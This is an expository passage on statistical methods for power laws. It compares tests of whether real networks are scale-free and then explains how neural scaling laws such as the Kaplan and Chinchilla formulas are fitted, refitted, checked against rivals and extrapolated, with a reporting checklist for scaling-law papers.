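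Broido and Clauset also ran a check that doesn't involve fitting a distribution. If α is between 2 and 3, the ratio ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩² should grow without limit as a network grows. Across the 3,662 graphs, they found little sign of this, and networks of 100 to 1,000 nodes often had larger ratios than networks thousands of times bigger. This is evidence against a universal law, but weaker evidence about any single network, because the check compares different networks instead of following one as it grows.

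### A definition that concerns only the limit

Voitalov and colleagues object that no realistic process produces an exact power law. Even preferential attachment, the model that made scale-free networks famous, only approaches one, so with a fixed cutoff and enough data, the bootstrap test would reject a power law for the networks this model generates. They therefore use regular variation, the looser definition described earlier, which fixes only the exponent in the limit.

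Their estimators come from extreme value theory, the study of the largest observations in a sample. The theory describes a tail by an index ξ (xi). For a power law, ξ = 1/(α − 1), so an exponent of 3 corresponds to an index of 0.5. The index is zero for the lognormal and the exponential, and negative for some distributions with a fixed maximum. Voitalov and colleagues used three estimators:

- The Hill estimator, described earlier as the maximum-likelihood formula, which assumes that the tail follows a power law.
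- The Moments and Kernel estimators, which don't assume this and can return an index of zero or less.

All three use a procedure called the double bootstrap to choose how many of the largest degrees to include. It picks the number that minimizes the expected error, whereas the KS rule picks the number that gives the closest fit.

Voitalov and colleagues count a list of degrees as a power law if all three estimates of ξ are above 0.25, which means an exponent below 5. They call this limit arbitrary. If any estimate is zero or negative, the list is not a power law, and every other list is "hardly power-law". They applied the rule to 115 networks of at least 1,000 nodes from another collection, the Koblenz Network Collection (KONECT). Bipartite networks link two kinds of node, such as users and groups, and have a list of degrees for each kind.

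| Type of network | Number | Power law in every list | Power law in at least one list | Exponent below 3 in every list | Exponent below 3 in at least one list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undirected | 35 | 49% | 49% | 29% | 29% |
| Directed | 49 | 24% | 82% | 6% | 45% |
| Bipartite | 31 | 35% | 74% | 13% | 55% |

These shares correspond to 40 of the 115 networks (35%) following a power law in every list and 80 (70%) in at least one. The two studies are closer on exponents below 3, the range that matters most for epidemics. Seventeen of the 115 networks (15%) have such an exponent in every list, compared with the 10% that Broido and Clauset grade as Strong. If one list is enough, the shares are 43% and 18%, respectively. These comparisons are rough because the networks and criteria differ.

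### Why a limiting law can't fail a test

Any finite sample is compatible with a limiting power law, because the law might start beyond the largest observation. Voitalov and colleagues give an example in which 4,999 of every 5,000 values are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the rest follow a power law with an exponent of 2. This distribution is regularly varying, but a sample of 1,000 will usually contain no value from the tail, so the estimators are applied only to values from the flat part.

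A sample can also look like a power law when the underlying distribution isn't one. A power law with an exponent of 2 and an exponential cutoff at 500 has no power-law tail in the limit, but with fewer than about 500 observations, hardly any lie beyond the cutoff, so the sample looks like a true power law. In one variant of preferential attachment, nodes attract links in proportion to their degree raised to the power 1.15. The limiting distribution is not a power law, but with an average degree of 4, the departure isn't noticeable until the network has about 10^17 nodes.

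Boughen, Lee and Palacios Ramirez (2025), in *A spliced preferential attachment model for degree distributions in networks*, studied growing networks in which a node with k links attracts new ones with strength b(k), where b(k) grows without limit. They proved that the degrees have a limiting power law if and only if the increase b(k + 1) − b(k) converges to a positive constant. If b(k) = k + 1, the increase is always 1 and the exponent is 3. If b(k) = (k + 1)^0.99, the increase shrinks towards zero and there is no power law, but it shrinks so slowly that it is still about 0.86 at a million links. No real network could reveal the difference, so whether a network is scale-free in the limit would have no practical effect.

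Boughen and colleagues fit a network growth rule that can change above some degree, partly because earlier work found many networks whose largest degrees are rarer than the rest of the degree distribution implies. *Degree distributions in networks* (Lee and Eastoe, 2020) reports a similar pattern in three of six data sets, whose log-log plots were at best straight in sections. Fitting Boughen and colleagues' rule gives an estimate of how strongly hubs attract links, but it can't test whether the tail follows a power law, because every version of the rule produces a power-law tail.

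### Finite-size scaling

A node can't have more links than there are other nodes, so the degree distribution of even an ideal scale-free network bends away from the power law at high degrees. Serafino, Cimini and colleagues (2019), in *True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects*, tested whether this limit explains the departures that the exact test detects. If it does, the bend should move to higher degrees in a predictable way as the network gets larger.

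Usually only one version of a network exists, so they made smaller ones:

1. Find the lower cutoff with the KS rule.
2. Pick a quarter, half and three-quarters of the nodes at random, keeping only the links between them. Do this 100 times for each size and average the degree distributions.
3. Multiply each survival function by k^(α − 1), which makes a power law flat. Plot the result against k · n^d, where d is a negative number that shifts the bends into line.
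4. Choose α and d so that the curves for the four sizes lie as close together as possible, and measure the remaining gap in units of statistical error.

They repeated part of the analysis using the number of links as the measure of size, which should give the same d. A network is strongly scale-free if the gap is at most 1 and the two values of d agree to within one standard error. It is weakly scale-free if the gap is at most 3 and the two values agree to within three standard errors.

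Serafino and colleagues kept only one or a few networks from each group of near-identical ones, which prevents fungal networks from dominating the result. Of their 185 networks from the two collections, 27% were strongly scale-free, 23% were weakly scale-free and 50% were not scale-free. Only 30% of their biological networks were not scale-free, compared with 63% in the Broido and Clauset study. The figure was 69% for social networks and 83% for infrastructure networks, such as roads and flights.

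The method classified 98% of 1,000 simulated preferential-attachment networks as strongly scale-free and the rest as weakly so. It is worse at excluding other distributions. Lognormal networks failed when their spread was modest but often passed when it was large. The test requires only as many nodes in the tail as the natural logarithm of the network's size, about 9 for 10,000 nodes and 14 for a million, whereas even Broido and Clauset's Weak grade requires 50. The network sizes it compares differ by only a factor of four, so the curves cannot separate much.

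In *Scale-freeness under node removal*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe a case where the test detects a difference that a simple comparison of curves misses. They removed 20% of the nodes from preferential-attachment networks of 100,000 nodes. When they removed nodes at random, a typical network had a gap of 1.25 and passed the test. When they removed mostly hubs, the gap was 18.2 and the network failed, even though its degrees were still closer to a scale-free reference distribution than to those of a network with random links.

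Serafino and colleagues also found that the largest degree grows roughly as n^(1/α), more slowly than n^(1/(α − 1)). In the epidemic example, this slower growth raises the threshold for a million nodes from 0.5% to about 3%. The exponent is 2.5 in both cases, so it doesn't determine the threshold of a finite network by itself.

### Testing a specific theory

In *How rare are power-law networks really?*, Artico, Smolyarenko and colleagues (2020) take a position between the two definitions. They test whether the tail could come from de Solla Price's model of growing citation networks, a form of preferential attachment with two adjustable parameters. The model approaches a power law gradually, so a network isn't rejected for the curvature that the theory predicts. A network can still fail the test, because the model specifies the whole tail and not only its limit.

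The test also allows for dependence between degrees, which can make the usual KS test too lenient in growing networks. Artico and colleagues controlled the test's power, its chance of rejecting the model when the tail departs from it by more than a set amount. Of 4,482 networks, almost 65% passed with a power of at least 80%. They treat this as a lower bound on the share of power-law networks, since other growth processes also give power laws. The bound holds only if the allowed departure is small enough to exclude lognormals and other distributions that don't approach a power law.

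These are the questions that the four methods answer:

| Study | Question | What counts against a power law |
|---|---|---|
| Broido and Clauset | Could the degrees above some cutoff come from an exact power law, and does a rival fit better? | Any departure large enough to detect, including one that the theory predicts |
| Voitalov and colleagues | If the degrees have a limiting power law, what is its exponent? | An estimated index of zero or less, but no sample can refute the law |
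| Serafino and colleagues | Do random parts of the network follow the same curve after rescaling? | Curves that stay apart |
| Artico and colleagues | Could the tail come from one particular growth model? | A departure from that model |

Broido and Clauset found no evidence of a power law in 49% of their data sets, and Serafino and colleagues rejected 50% of theirs. Yet the first study concludes that scale-free networks are rare, and the second that scale invariance is a feature of many real networks. Much of the dispute is over how to describe a mixed result. The evidence against the original claim that scale-free structure is universal is clearer, because each of these studies found many networks that don't qualify as scale-free.

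Holme suggests keeping both meanings of "scale-free" under separate names, "statistical" for a pattern in finite data and "emergent" for the result of letting a growth process run forever. A claim of the emergent kind needs evidence about growth, and a single snapshot of a network provides little. Several snapshots over time would help, but Voitalov and colleagues leave open how to build a test from them.

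### What to ask for

Calculating an epidemic threshold may not require an exponent, because the formula uses only ⟨k⟩ and ⟨k²⟩, which can be computed from the full list of degrees. A lognormal degree distribution with σ = 2 and an average of six links has a finite variance, but in networks of a million nodes or more its threshold is only 0.3% to 0.4%, lower than the 0.5% in the power-law example. Broido and Clauset agree that scale-free models can be useful for such calculations even when the degrees are merely heavy-tailed.

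The exponent is more useful for predicting what happens as a network grows. In that case, besides the cutoff and the number of nodes in the tail, it helps to ask:

- Which degrees does it describe? Incoming and outgoing links can follow different laws.
- How large is the largest degree?
- Do several estimators and cutoffs put the exponent on the same side of 3? Voitalov and colleagues report no confidence intervals, because nobody knows how fast their estimators converge, and Wang found that the handling of ties alone can move an estimate across that boundary.
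- What evidence is there that the network will keep growing by the same process?

For the Internet, treated as a network of independently run networks, the exponent is much more certain than whether the data follow a power law exactly. The 2009 study estimated the exponent at 2.12 and Wang at 2.10, and all three estimators that Voitalov and colleagues used put it below 3. Tests of an exact power law give conflicting results. The data in the 2009 study passed, but Gerlach and Altmann's test rejected the law, and only about half of the snapshots in the Broido and Clauset collection reach the Strong grade.

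## Fitting a neural scaling law

To fit a neural scaling law, a researcher trains models of several sizes, or on several amounts of data, measures each one's loss, and fits a curve to the results. Regression works badly on histograms and survival functions, but it is the natural method here because every point has its own measured loss. The Hill estimator and the KS bootstrap, two of the main tools for distributions, don't work on such data. The Hill estimator would only describe the model sizes the researcher chose to train, and the KS bootstrap needs a sample from a distribution, which a set of training runs isn't.

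Three lessons do carry over. A scaling law needs a stated range. A good fit means little until someone has tried rival formulas on the same runs. A straight line on logarithmic axes is weak evidence, and a scaling law of the usual kind shouldn't produce one.

### The two standard formulas

Kaplan and colleagues described the loss L of a language model with

L(N, D) = [(N_c / N)^(a/b) + D_c / D]^b

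where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads) in the training data. The fit supplies the four constants N_c, D_c, a and b. With unlimited data, the second term vanishes and the loss is (N_c/N)^a, the pure power law with the exponent of 0.076 described earlier. If N and D both keep growing, the loss in this formula approaches zero.

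In 2022 Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a different formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Researchers call it the Chinchilla formula, after the language model from the same study. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with an unlimited model and unlimited data because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms are the extra loss from limited model size and limited data.

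Developers use these formulas to divide a computing budget. Training takes about C = 6ND arithmetic operations, so at a fixed budget a larger model has to make do with fewer tokens. In the Chinchilla formula the loss is lowest where a·A/N^a = b·B/D^b. Combining this with C = 6ND gives

N ∝ C^(b/(a+b)) and D ∝ C^(a/(a+b))

The fitted exponents therefore determine how a developer should divide extra compute between model size and data. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov refitted the formula to the DeepMind runs in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) and got a = 0.347 and b = 0.367. With these values, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 3.3 times as large and use about 3.1 times as much data. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended a model 5.4 times as large and only 1.9 times as much data.

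Much of this disagreement comes from how the researchers counted parameters. A language model's embeddings, which store a list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary, make up a large share of the parameters in a small model. Barkeshli and colleagues trained small two-layer models and found that the best model size grew as compute to the power 0.74 when they left embeddings out of N. This is close to the 0.73 of Kaplan and colleagues, though the exponent for data was 0.39, compared with Kaplan's 0.27. When they included embeddings in N, model size and data grew at nearly equal rates, as in the DeepMind study.

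### What a missing constant does

Suppose the true law is

L = 1.8 + 2N^(−0.35)

with N in any convenient unit, such as millions of parameters, and with enough data that D doesn't matter. The last column of the table shows a pure power law, fitted as a straight line on logarithmic axes to the three smallest models.

| N | True loss | Slope since the previous row | Pure power law fitted to the first three rows |
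|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.80 | | 3.71 |
| 10 | 2.69 | −0.15 | 2.82 |
| 100 | 2.20 | −0.09 | 2.15 |
| 1,000 | 1.98 | −0.05 | 1.63 |
| 10,000 | 1.88 | −0.02 | 1.24 |
| 100,000 | 1.84 | −0.01 | 0.95 |

The line fits the three rows closely, with an r² of 0.98 and errors of at most 5%. But its exponent is 0.12 instead of 0.35, and at N = 100,000 it predicts a loss of 0.95 when the true value is 1.84. Beyond about N = 440, it predicts losses below 1.8, which no model can reach. Within the fitted range, the only sign of a problem is that the true loss is above the line at both ends and below it in the middle.

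Barkeshli and colleagues measured the effect on six real models from Pythia, a family of language models trained on the same 300 billion tokens. Leaving the constant out of the fit nearly halved the exponent and made the squared error almost ten times larger. They expect that the same thing happened to an exponent of 0.07 that Henighan and colleagues published in 2020, which also came from a fit without a constant.

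Including the constant creates a different difficulty, because it has to be estimated from the data. Suppose a researcher fits all three constants to only the first three rows of the table. If the measured loss at N = 100 is 0.02 too high, an error of less than 1%, the fit gives a floor of 1.86 and an exponent of 0.37. If it is 0.02 too low, the floor is 1.73 and the exponent 0.33. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) describes the uncertainty in the floor as coupled to the uncertainty in the other two constants. Subtracting a guessed floor and fitting a straight line to the remainder doesn't help, because an error in the guess makes the remaining points curve.

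You can find the exponent without knowing the floor, because the floor cancels when you subtract one loss from another. In the example, the loss falls by 1.107 in the first tenfold step, by 0.494 in the second and by 0.221 in the third. Each drop is 45% of the one before, which gives the exponent, since 0.45 is 10^(−0.35). Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) used this method on about 1,000 language models in *Predictable Scale*. For each model size, they plotted how much the loss fell when the data grew by a factor of √2. On logarithmic axes the drops followed a straight line with an r² of 0.98, which is better evidence for a power law in the data than a straight line through the losses would be. However, noise affects the drops more than the losses. In the last step of the table the loss falls by only 0.044, so errors of 0.02 in each of the two runs could nearly hide it.

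### Refitting the Chinchilla runs

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best division of compute in three ways, the third by fitting their formula to all the runs. They did not publish the underlying losses. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed them from the plots and found that the published formula did not fit them and gave a different answer from the other two methods. They traced this to the fitting algorithm, which had stopped before it reached the best fit, and to rounding of the constants printed in the paper.

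Rounding the fitted exponents matters because the formula raises enormous numbers to those powers. With the constants from the refit by Barkeshli and colleagues (E = 1.8172, A = 477.82, B = 2143.62, a = 0.3473, b = 0.3672), the formula gives a loss of 2.062 for a model with 10 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens. Rounding the exponents to 0.35 and 0.37 lowers the predicted loss to 2.046, which removes 6.5% of the loss above the floor E. The same rounding lowers the predicted loss for every large model.

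The published confidence intervals were also about 35 times too narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that intervals so tight would need more than 600,000 training runs, but DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500, and intervals narrow with the square root of the number of runs. After Besiroglu and colleagues corrected the fit, the third method agreed with the other two. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) perturbed the original method and concluded that its advice on dividing compute is robust.

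Barkeshli and colleagues then tested whether the Chinchilla formula has the right shape, citing the 2009 critique by Clauset and colleagues as the reason to check. From the 245 reconstructed runs they dropped the five with the highest losses, which looked like training failures. They fitted the Chinchilla formula to the other 240, and then fitted a separate curve E + B/D^b for each model size. The separate curves had about a sixth of the squared error of the Chinchilla fit. The exponent b mostly ranged from 0.3 to 0.6 across model sizes, with an average of 0.41, while the Chinchilla formula allows only one value for all sizes.

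Some of that improvement is automatic, because the separate curves have three constants for every model size and the joint formula has five in total. The same study made a fairer comparison by holding out a random fifth of the runs, repeated over 20 splits. A small neural network and a standard smoothing method, neither of which assumes a power law, predicted the held-out losses with almost half the squared error of the Chinchilla formula. Barkeshli and colleagues recommend replacing the formula with methods like these. But the held-out runs lie among the fitted ones, so this test doesn't show how well such flexible methods predict losses outside the range of the data.

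The neural network fits better than the Chinchilla formula but gives nearly the same practical answer. The best model size grows as compute to the power 0.48 under the neural network and 0.51 under the Chinchilla formula, and the best amount of data grows as compute to the power 0.50 and 0.49, respectively.

### Rival formulas

The Chinchilla formula implies that extra data helps every model equally. Doubling the data from D to 2D lowers the loss by B(1 − 2^(−b))/D^b, whatever the model's size. The study of 1,000 models checked this and found that the improvement depends on model size in a systematic way. Its authors therefore let the exponent for data change with N, in a formula they call Farseer. Other researchers have changed the formula for other reasons:

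| Formula | Loss | Constants | What it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | [(N_c/N)^(a/b) + D_c/D]^b | 4 | Benefit of data depends on model size |
| Chinchilla | E + A/N^a + B/D^b | 5 | A floor |
| Two-term power law | E + B/C^c + F/C^f | 5 | A fast early decline and a slow later one |
| Farseer | U(N) + B(N)/D^(b(N)) | 9 | An exponent for data that changes with model size |
| Saturating formula | E + (L₀ − E) · h/(1 + h), with h = A/N^a + B/T^b + G·N^g/D^d | 8 | An upper limit L₀, repeated data and overfitting |

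In Farseer, U, B and b are each an exponential function of a power of N. In the saturating formula, T is the number of tokens the model sees, including repeats, and D is the number excluding repeats.

Barkeshli and colleagues tested their one-variable power laws against an exponential curve with a floor. They report that the power law's squared error was 50 to 100 times smaller when the data varied, and 5 to 100 times smaller in all but one case when the model size varied. When the data varied, the average errors they print for individual experiments give a wider range, from about 6 times smaller for four-layer models on web text to about 390 times smaller for artificial text in which each token depends only on the one before. The exponential is a weak alternative because most of its fall happens within a thirtyfold range, and it can't follow a loss that keeps declining over several factors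 of ten. As with distributions, beating it is a minimum requirement, and the formulas in the table are a harder test.

In *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues (2026) compared optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model's parameters during training, on models of 46 million to 2.6 billion parameters. A single power law with a floor fitted the loss against compute with an r² of 0.997. Adding a second power-law term raised the r² to 0.9999 and lowered the fitted floor from 1.05 to 0.11. The two exponents were about 0.2 and 0.03.

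The 0.11 should not be read as the unpredictability of English. The slow term has an exponent of 0.03, so halving it takes about ten billion times more compute, and within any realistic range it acts as a slowly falling floor. The r² of 0.9999 is less impressive than it looks, because each optimizer's curve is fitted to about nine model sizes with four constants of its own and a floor shared with the other optimizers.

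Even the single power law didn't have a definite exponent. Ferbach and colleagues fitted it repeatedly to the same runs with different upper limits on the floor:

| Upper limit on the floor | Fitted floor | Fitted exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.048 |
| 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.050 |
| 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.055 |
| 2.00 | 0.89 | 0.068 |
| 95% of the lowest observed loss | 1.05 | 0.074 |

The curves in the top and bottom rows never differ by more than about 0.08 over the measured range, and they differ by 0.01 at the upper end of that range. None of the fitted floors reaches its limit, which is odd, because a limit that the best fit doesn't reach shouldn't affect the fit. The fitting algorithm probably stopped at different points in a region where many combinations of floor and exponent fit almost equally well. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) calls such situations the Rashomon effect, a name a statistician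 took from the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event.

A high r² doesn't show which formula is better, just as it doesn't confirm a power-law distribution. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a formula with Chinchilla's exponents and a link between model size and data like that of Kaplan and colleagues. Its r² on the Farseer runs was 0.998, against 0.995 for the Chinchilla formula, but on larger models left out of the fit, the Chinchilla formula's error was about three times that of the new formula. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), which proposes another formula, includes held-out runs in every plot of its results. This is a good habit because readers can see which points the curve was fitted to and which it predicted.

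*Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026), which proposed the saturating formula, has the broadest comparison so far. It fitted that formula and five others to nine sets of runs, five of them from published language-model studies. In each set, roughly a tenth of the runs were held out, either those that used the most compute or those with the most data. The saturating formula had the lowest error in 16 of the 18 tests. On the Chinchilla runs that used the most compute, its typical error was 0.8%, compared with 1.5% for Farseer and 2.3% for the Chinchilla formula. Farseer did well on language models but very badly on small networks trained to read handwritten digits, where its typical prediction was off by a factor of about four. This may be because Farseer's formula, which has nine constants, was built for language models and doesn't have a sensible shape on other kinds of data.

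Bryant and Liu overstate how certain it is that their formula predicts better than its rivals. They drew 200 bootstrap samples of the training runs, refitted their formula and a rival to each, and counted how often theirs predicted better. They then treated the 200 results as independent coin flips and reported every win as significant at p < 0.001. But researchers can choose how many bootstrap samples to draw, and with enough of them any lead becomes statistically significant. In one test their formula beat its closest rival in only 62% of the samples, and the remaining 38% is a better guide to the uncertainty than the p-value.

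Theory doesn't yet single out one formula. Loss can follow a power law even when the training data don't, although a popular explanation traces scaling laws to power laws in the data, such as Zipf's law for words. Barkeshli and colleagues trained models to predict the next step of random walks on a random network of about 8,000 nodes with no power law in its links. The loss still followed a power law with a floor, with average exponents of 1.03 for model size and 0.75 for data. A power law in the data may still affect the exponents. In a physics review, *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) warn that the exponents aren't necessarily universal, and that the formula itself may be an artifact of fits with too little freedom.

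### Decisions that change the law

Before anyone fits a curve, somebody has decided which models to train, how to train them and how to count their parameters. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed 51 papers on scaling and found that most leave out details that a reader would need to repeat the work:

| What the paper provides | Papers out of 51 |
|---|---|
| A quantified scaling law | 45 |
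| A description of how the models were trained | 40 |
| Definitions of the variables | 36 |
| A description of the evaluation | 29 |
| A description of the curve fitting | 28 |
| Code for the analysis | 19 |
| The measured losses or the trained models | 17 |

Most of the papers did not meaningfully validate their law. Those that did mainly checked whether larger models followed the curve. The papers that reported their number of data points used between four and several hundred, but usually fewer than 50.

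Li and colleagues then refitted the Chinchilla formula, changing one decision at a time. They used the reconstructed DeepMind runs, a published set of models with up to 901 million parameters, and their own models with 12 million to 1 billion parameters. Nearly every decision had an effect, and a few of the results are worrying.

The range of runs used to fit a scaling law can determine the optimal number of tokens per parameter it predicts. A rule of thumb from the DeepMind study is to train on about 20. When Li and colleagues kept only runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter, the predicted optimum at large budgets was below 18. When they kept only runs with at least 22, it was above 22. A study that explores only one side of the optimum may therefore reproduce its starting assumption about where the optimum lies. Removing the largest models also shifted the predicted optimum a lot.

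The fitted law also depends on the training recipe. The learning rate sets how large a step the optimizer takes, and its best value changes with model size. Li and colleagues compared searching carefully for the best rate at every size with using several fixed rates, and the fitted laws differed greatly. The lowest fitting error came from a fixed rate that was best only for the largest models. A small error therefore shows only that the formula fits those runs, which may all have the same flaw.

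The fitted law can also depend on where the fitting algorithm starts, because the algorithm improves an initial guess step by step and can stop before it reaches the best fit. When it started from the constants that DeepMind had published, it returned almost the same constants for the reconstructed runs. A search from 4,500 starting points found a different law that fitted better. Recovering a published result is therefore little evidence for it when the search started from that result.

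Some decisions mattered less. Leaving embeddings out of the compute count made almost no difference, although leaving them out of N changed the law substantially for one data set. Most of the fitting algorithms gave similar results, with a few unexplained exceptions.

Li and colleagues also tried the formula from Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 paper and consistently got the absurd result that the best amount of training data is one token. They blame details missing from that paper. The reason may be simpler, because they print both fractions in the formula upside down in their survey, as N/N_c and D/D_c. If they fitted that version with a positive exponent b, the loss would rise with more data, and one token would be best.

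### Noise, logarithms and checkpoints

Measured losses contain error because runs with the same settings but different random starting values end at slightly different losses, the search for good settings is never complete, and the evaluation text is finite. The scatter between repeated runs provides a goodness-of-fit test for the scaling law. If the losses lie much further from the fitted curve than repeated runs lie from one another, the formula is wrong, however high the r². The residuals (measured loss minus fitted loss) should also look like noise. Zhao suggests that a systematic pattern in them may indicate a regime change, an effect of the data mixture or a problem with the optimizer.

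Most fits minimize some version of the squared error, measured either on the loss or on its logarithm. The choice matters fairly little if researchers take the logarithm of the whole loss. In the worked example, an error of 0.02 is 0.5% of the loss at N = 1 and 1.1% at N = 100,000. The choice matters much more if they subtract the floor first. The remainder at N = 100,000 is 0.036, so the same error is 56% of it, compared with 1% at N = 1. Li and colleagues advise against taking logarithms to turn the formula into a straight line, because this exaggerates errors at small values, but they found the practice very common.

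Many studies fit the curve with the Huber loss, which grows quadratically for small residuals and linearly for large ones, so a single failed run has limited influence on the fit. It doesn't protect against a flaw that shifts many runs in the same direction.

Errors also vary in size. In the Farseer runs, the residual noise shrank from about 0.002 bits per character for the smallest models to 0.0004 for the largest. The usual remedy, weighting each point by one over its variance, would give the largest models about 25 times the weight of the smallest. With equal weights, the fit mostly follows the small models, which are numerous because they take little compute to train.

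The effect of an error on the fitted slope depends on which run it is in, as well as on its size. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) calculates this effect for a pure power law, with runs evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. With five runs, an error in the smallest or largest run changes the slope twice as much as the same error in the run next to it, and an error in the middle run doesn't change the slope at all. Researchers often have enough compute to do the largest run only once, with the least tuning.

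Uneven tuning alone can bend the curve. In principle, each point in a scaling study is the lowest loss over all reasonable settings. Barkeshli and colleagues tried 14 learning rates with three random starts each and kept the best result. If small models get a thorough search and large ones don't, the large models' losses are too high and the fitted law looks flatter than it should. Barkeshli and colleagues also suggest that perfect tuning at every size might remove the power law in model size altogether, because training often fails to find the best solution a small model could represent. A scaling law therefore describes models trained by a particular recipe.

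To get more points from the same budget, researchers often record the loss at several checkpoints during each run. Hoffmann and colleagues used checkpoints from the last 15% of training. Li and colleagues found that adding checkpoints sometimes gave steadier fits, but not reliably. Checkpoints from one run share the same random start, the same settings and much of the same data, so their errors are correlated. The average of ten measurements whose errors have a correlation of 0.9 is only about as precise as the average of 1.1 independent ones. A confidence interval that treats all ten as independent will be about three times too narrow. The solution is to resample whole runs, as Baquero and Menezes did with whole groups in their Bitcoin payment data.

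A checkpoint in the middle of a run also has a higher loss than a model that was meant to stop there, because the learning rate normally falls towards the end of training and much of the improvement comes in that phase. Bryant and Liu avoided this in most of their experiments by keeping the rate steady and branching off a short cooldown at each budget they measured. This makes the losses comparable, but the branches still come from one run.

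For their one-variable curves, Barkeshli and colleagues calculated intervals with a bootstrap designed for regression. They kept the model sizes fixed, randomly flipped the sign of each residual, added the residuals back to the fitted curve, refitted, and repeated this 4,000 times. Each point keeps the size of its own residual, so the method suits data with uneven noise. But it assumes that the formula is right and the range is fixed. Barkeshli and colleagues found that the constants were sensitive to the range of runs in nearly every fit, including those to the DeepMind data. Their intervals leave out the uncertainty from choosing that range, just as an interval for a distribution's exponent leaves out uncertainty when it treats the lower cutoff as known.

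### What a scaling-law paper should report

Li and colleagues offer a checklist that covers the formula, the training, the data collection and the fitting. With the other problems above added, a reader should be able to find:

- **The formula and its rivals.** The paper should say why it uses this formula, and show how at least one serious alternative does on the same runs. An exponential doesn't count as serious.
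- **The range.** This means the smallest and largest N and D, and the range of tokens per parameter. The recommended ratio should lie well inside that range.
- **The counting rules.** Does N include embeddings? How did the researchers calculate compute?
- **The recipe.** How did they choose the learning rate and other settings at each size, and did the largest models get as thorough a search as the smallest?
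- **The data points.** How many separate runs are there, how many checkpoints come from each, and which runs did the researchers drop?
- **The fit.** This includes the error measure, the algorithm, the starting points and the constants to at least four significant figures.
- **The floor.** Its uncertainty should appear next to that of the exponent, along with the exponents that result from other plausible floors.
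- **The uncertainty.** The intervals should come from resampling whole runs. It also helps to see the constants again after removing the smallest models, and after removing the largest.
- **The residuals.** A plot of them against N and D shows whether the curve bends away from the data, and repeated runs show how much scatter to expect.
- **Held-out runs.** These should be the largest ones, fixed before the fitting starts. Zhao's standard for a useful law is that it predicts held-out runs at the scale where people will make decisions.
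- **The losses themselves.** With a plain table of N, D and loss, nobody has to reconstruct the data from a figure.

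## How far a neural scaling law can be extrapolated

Researchers fit scaling laws to small models, which they can train many times, and use the curve to predict the performance of a large model they can train only once. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compares training methods in runs of up to 10^19 arithmetic operations. Li and colleagues, who trained the 1,000 models behind Farseer, report that training the most advanced language models often takes more than 10^25 operations. A law fitted at the first scale would have to hold over another factor of a million to reach the second.

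### Where the power law starts and stops

*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness et al., 2017) divides a neural network's learning curve into three regions. With very little data, the model does hardly better than guessing. Then the error falls as a power of the amount of data. Finally it flattens near a level that more data can't lower. The power law, like a power-law distribution, therefore has a lower cutoff and an upper end.

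The random-walk experiment of Barkeshli and colleagues shows where a lower cutoff can come from. Their network had 8,192 nodes and 53,292 links, and each step of the walk went to a random neighbour. A program could learn this by counting how often each step occurs. The error in a counted probability shrinks as 1/√D, where D is the number of training tokens, and the extra loss is proportional to the square of that error. The loss is therefore

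L = E + B/D

plus terms that shrink faster. For this network, the standard formula for counted frequencies puts B at about 49,000. The extra loss would be 0.05 after a million tokens and 0.005 after ten million. But there are about 107,000 possible steps, since the walk can cross each link in both directions. With only 100,000 tokens a typical step has appeared about once, and the 1/D law hasn't started yet.

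The trained models produced a power law from data that contained none. They learned with an exponent of 0.75 instead of 1, which is slower. The curves were similar on networks of 1,000 and 50,000 nodes.

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), Michaud and colleagues assume that a model learns separate skills in order of how often they are needed to predict text, and that the frequency of the skill ranked k is proportional to k^(−(a + 1)). After the model has learned the first n skills, the remaining loss comes from the rarer ones, whose total frequency is proportional to n^(−a). If the number of skills a model can hold is proportional to its number of parameters, the loss is a power law in model size with exponent a. A skill must also appear often enough in the training data, so a model trained on D samples can learn only about D^(1/(a + 1)) skills, which gives a data exponent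 of a/(a + 1).

The sum assumes infinitely many skills. If a is 0.35 and there are only a million skills, the remaining loss is 9% below the power law after the model has learned 1,000 skills and 45% below it after 100,000. The simplest version of the theory also predicts the wrong exponents for real models. A size exponent of 0.35 implies a data exponent of 0.26, but the data exponent in the refitted Chinchilla formula is 0.37.

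Caballero and colleagues allow the slope to change partway, in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022). With one break, their formula is

L = E + K · x^(−c) · (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−g·f)

where x is the model size, data or compute. Well below the break at d, the part of the loss above the floor falls with exponent c. Well above it, the exponent is c + g. The constant f sets how gradual the change is, and every further break adds three more constants.

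A sharp break has almost no effect on the loss at scales well below it. If f is 0.25 and g is 0.2, the last factor lowers the loss above the floor by 37% at ten times the break, but by only 0.0005% at a tenth of it, which is too small a change to detect in any training run. The formula can describe a break that has at least begun, but a researcher whose largest run is well short of a break has no data for locating it.

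### Predicting larger models

Li and colleagues tested Farseer on held-out models larger than those in the fit. When they fitted it to models of up to 1.9 billion parameters, its prediction for models of 6.4 billion was off by 0.60%. When the fit included models of up to 5.4 billion, the error fell to 0.06%. Some of that improvement comes from the additional points and some from the shorter extrapolation, and the test doesn't separate the two. A version fitted to models trained on a mixture of English and Chinese text had a similar error, 0.08%, on models of 3.2 billion parameters.

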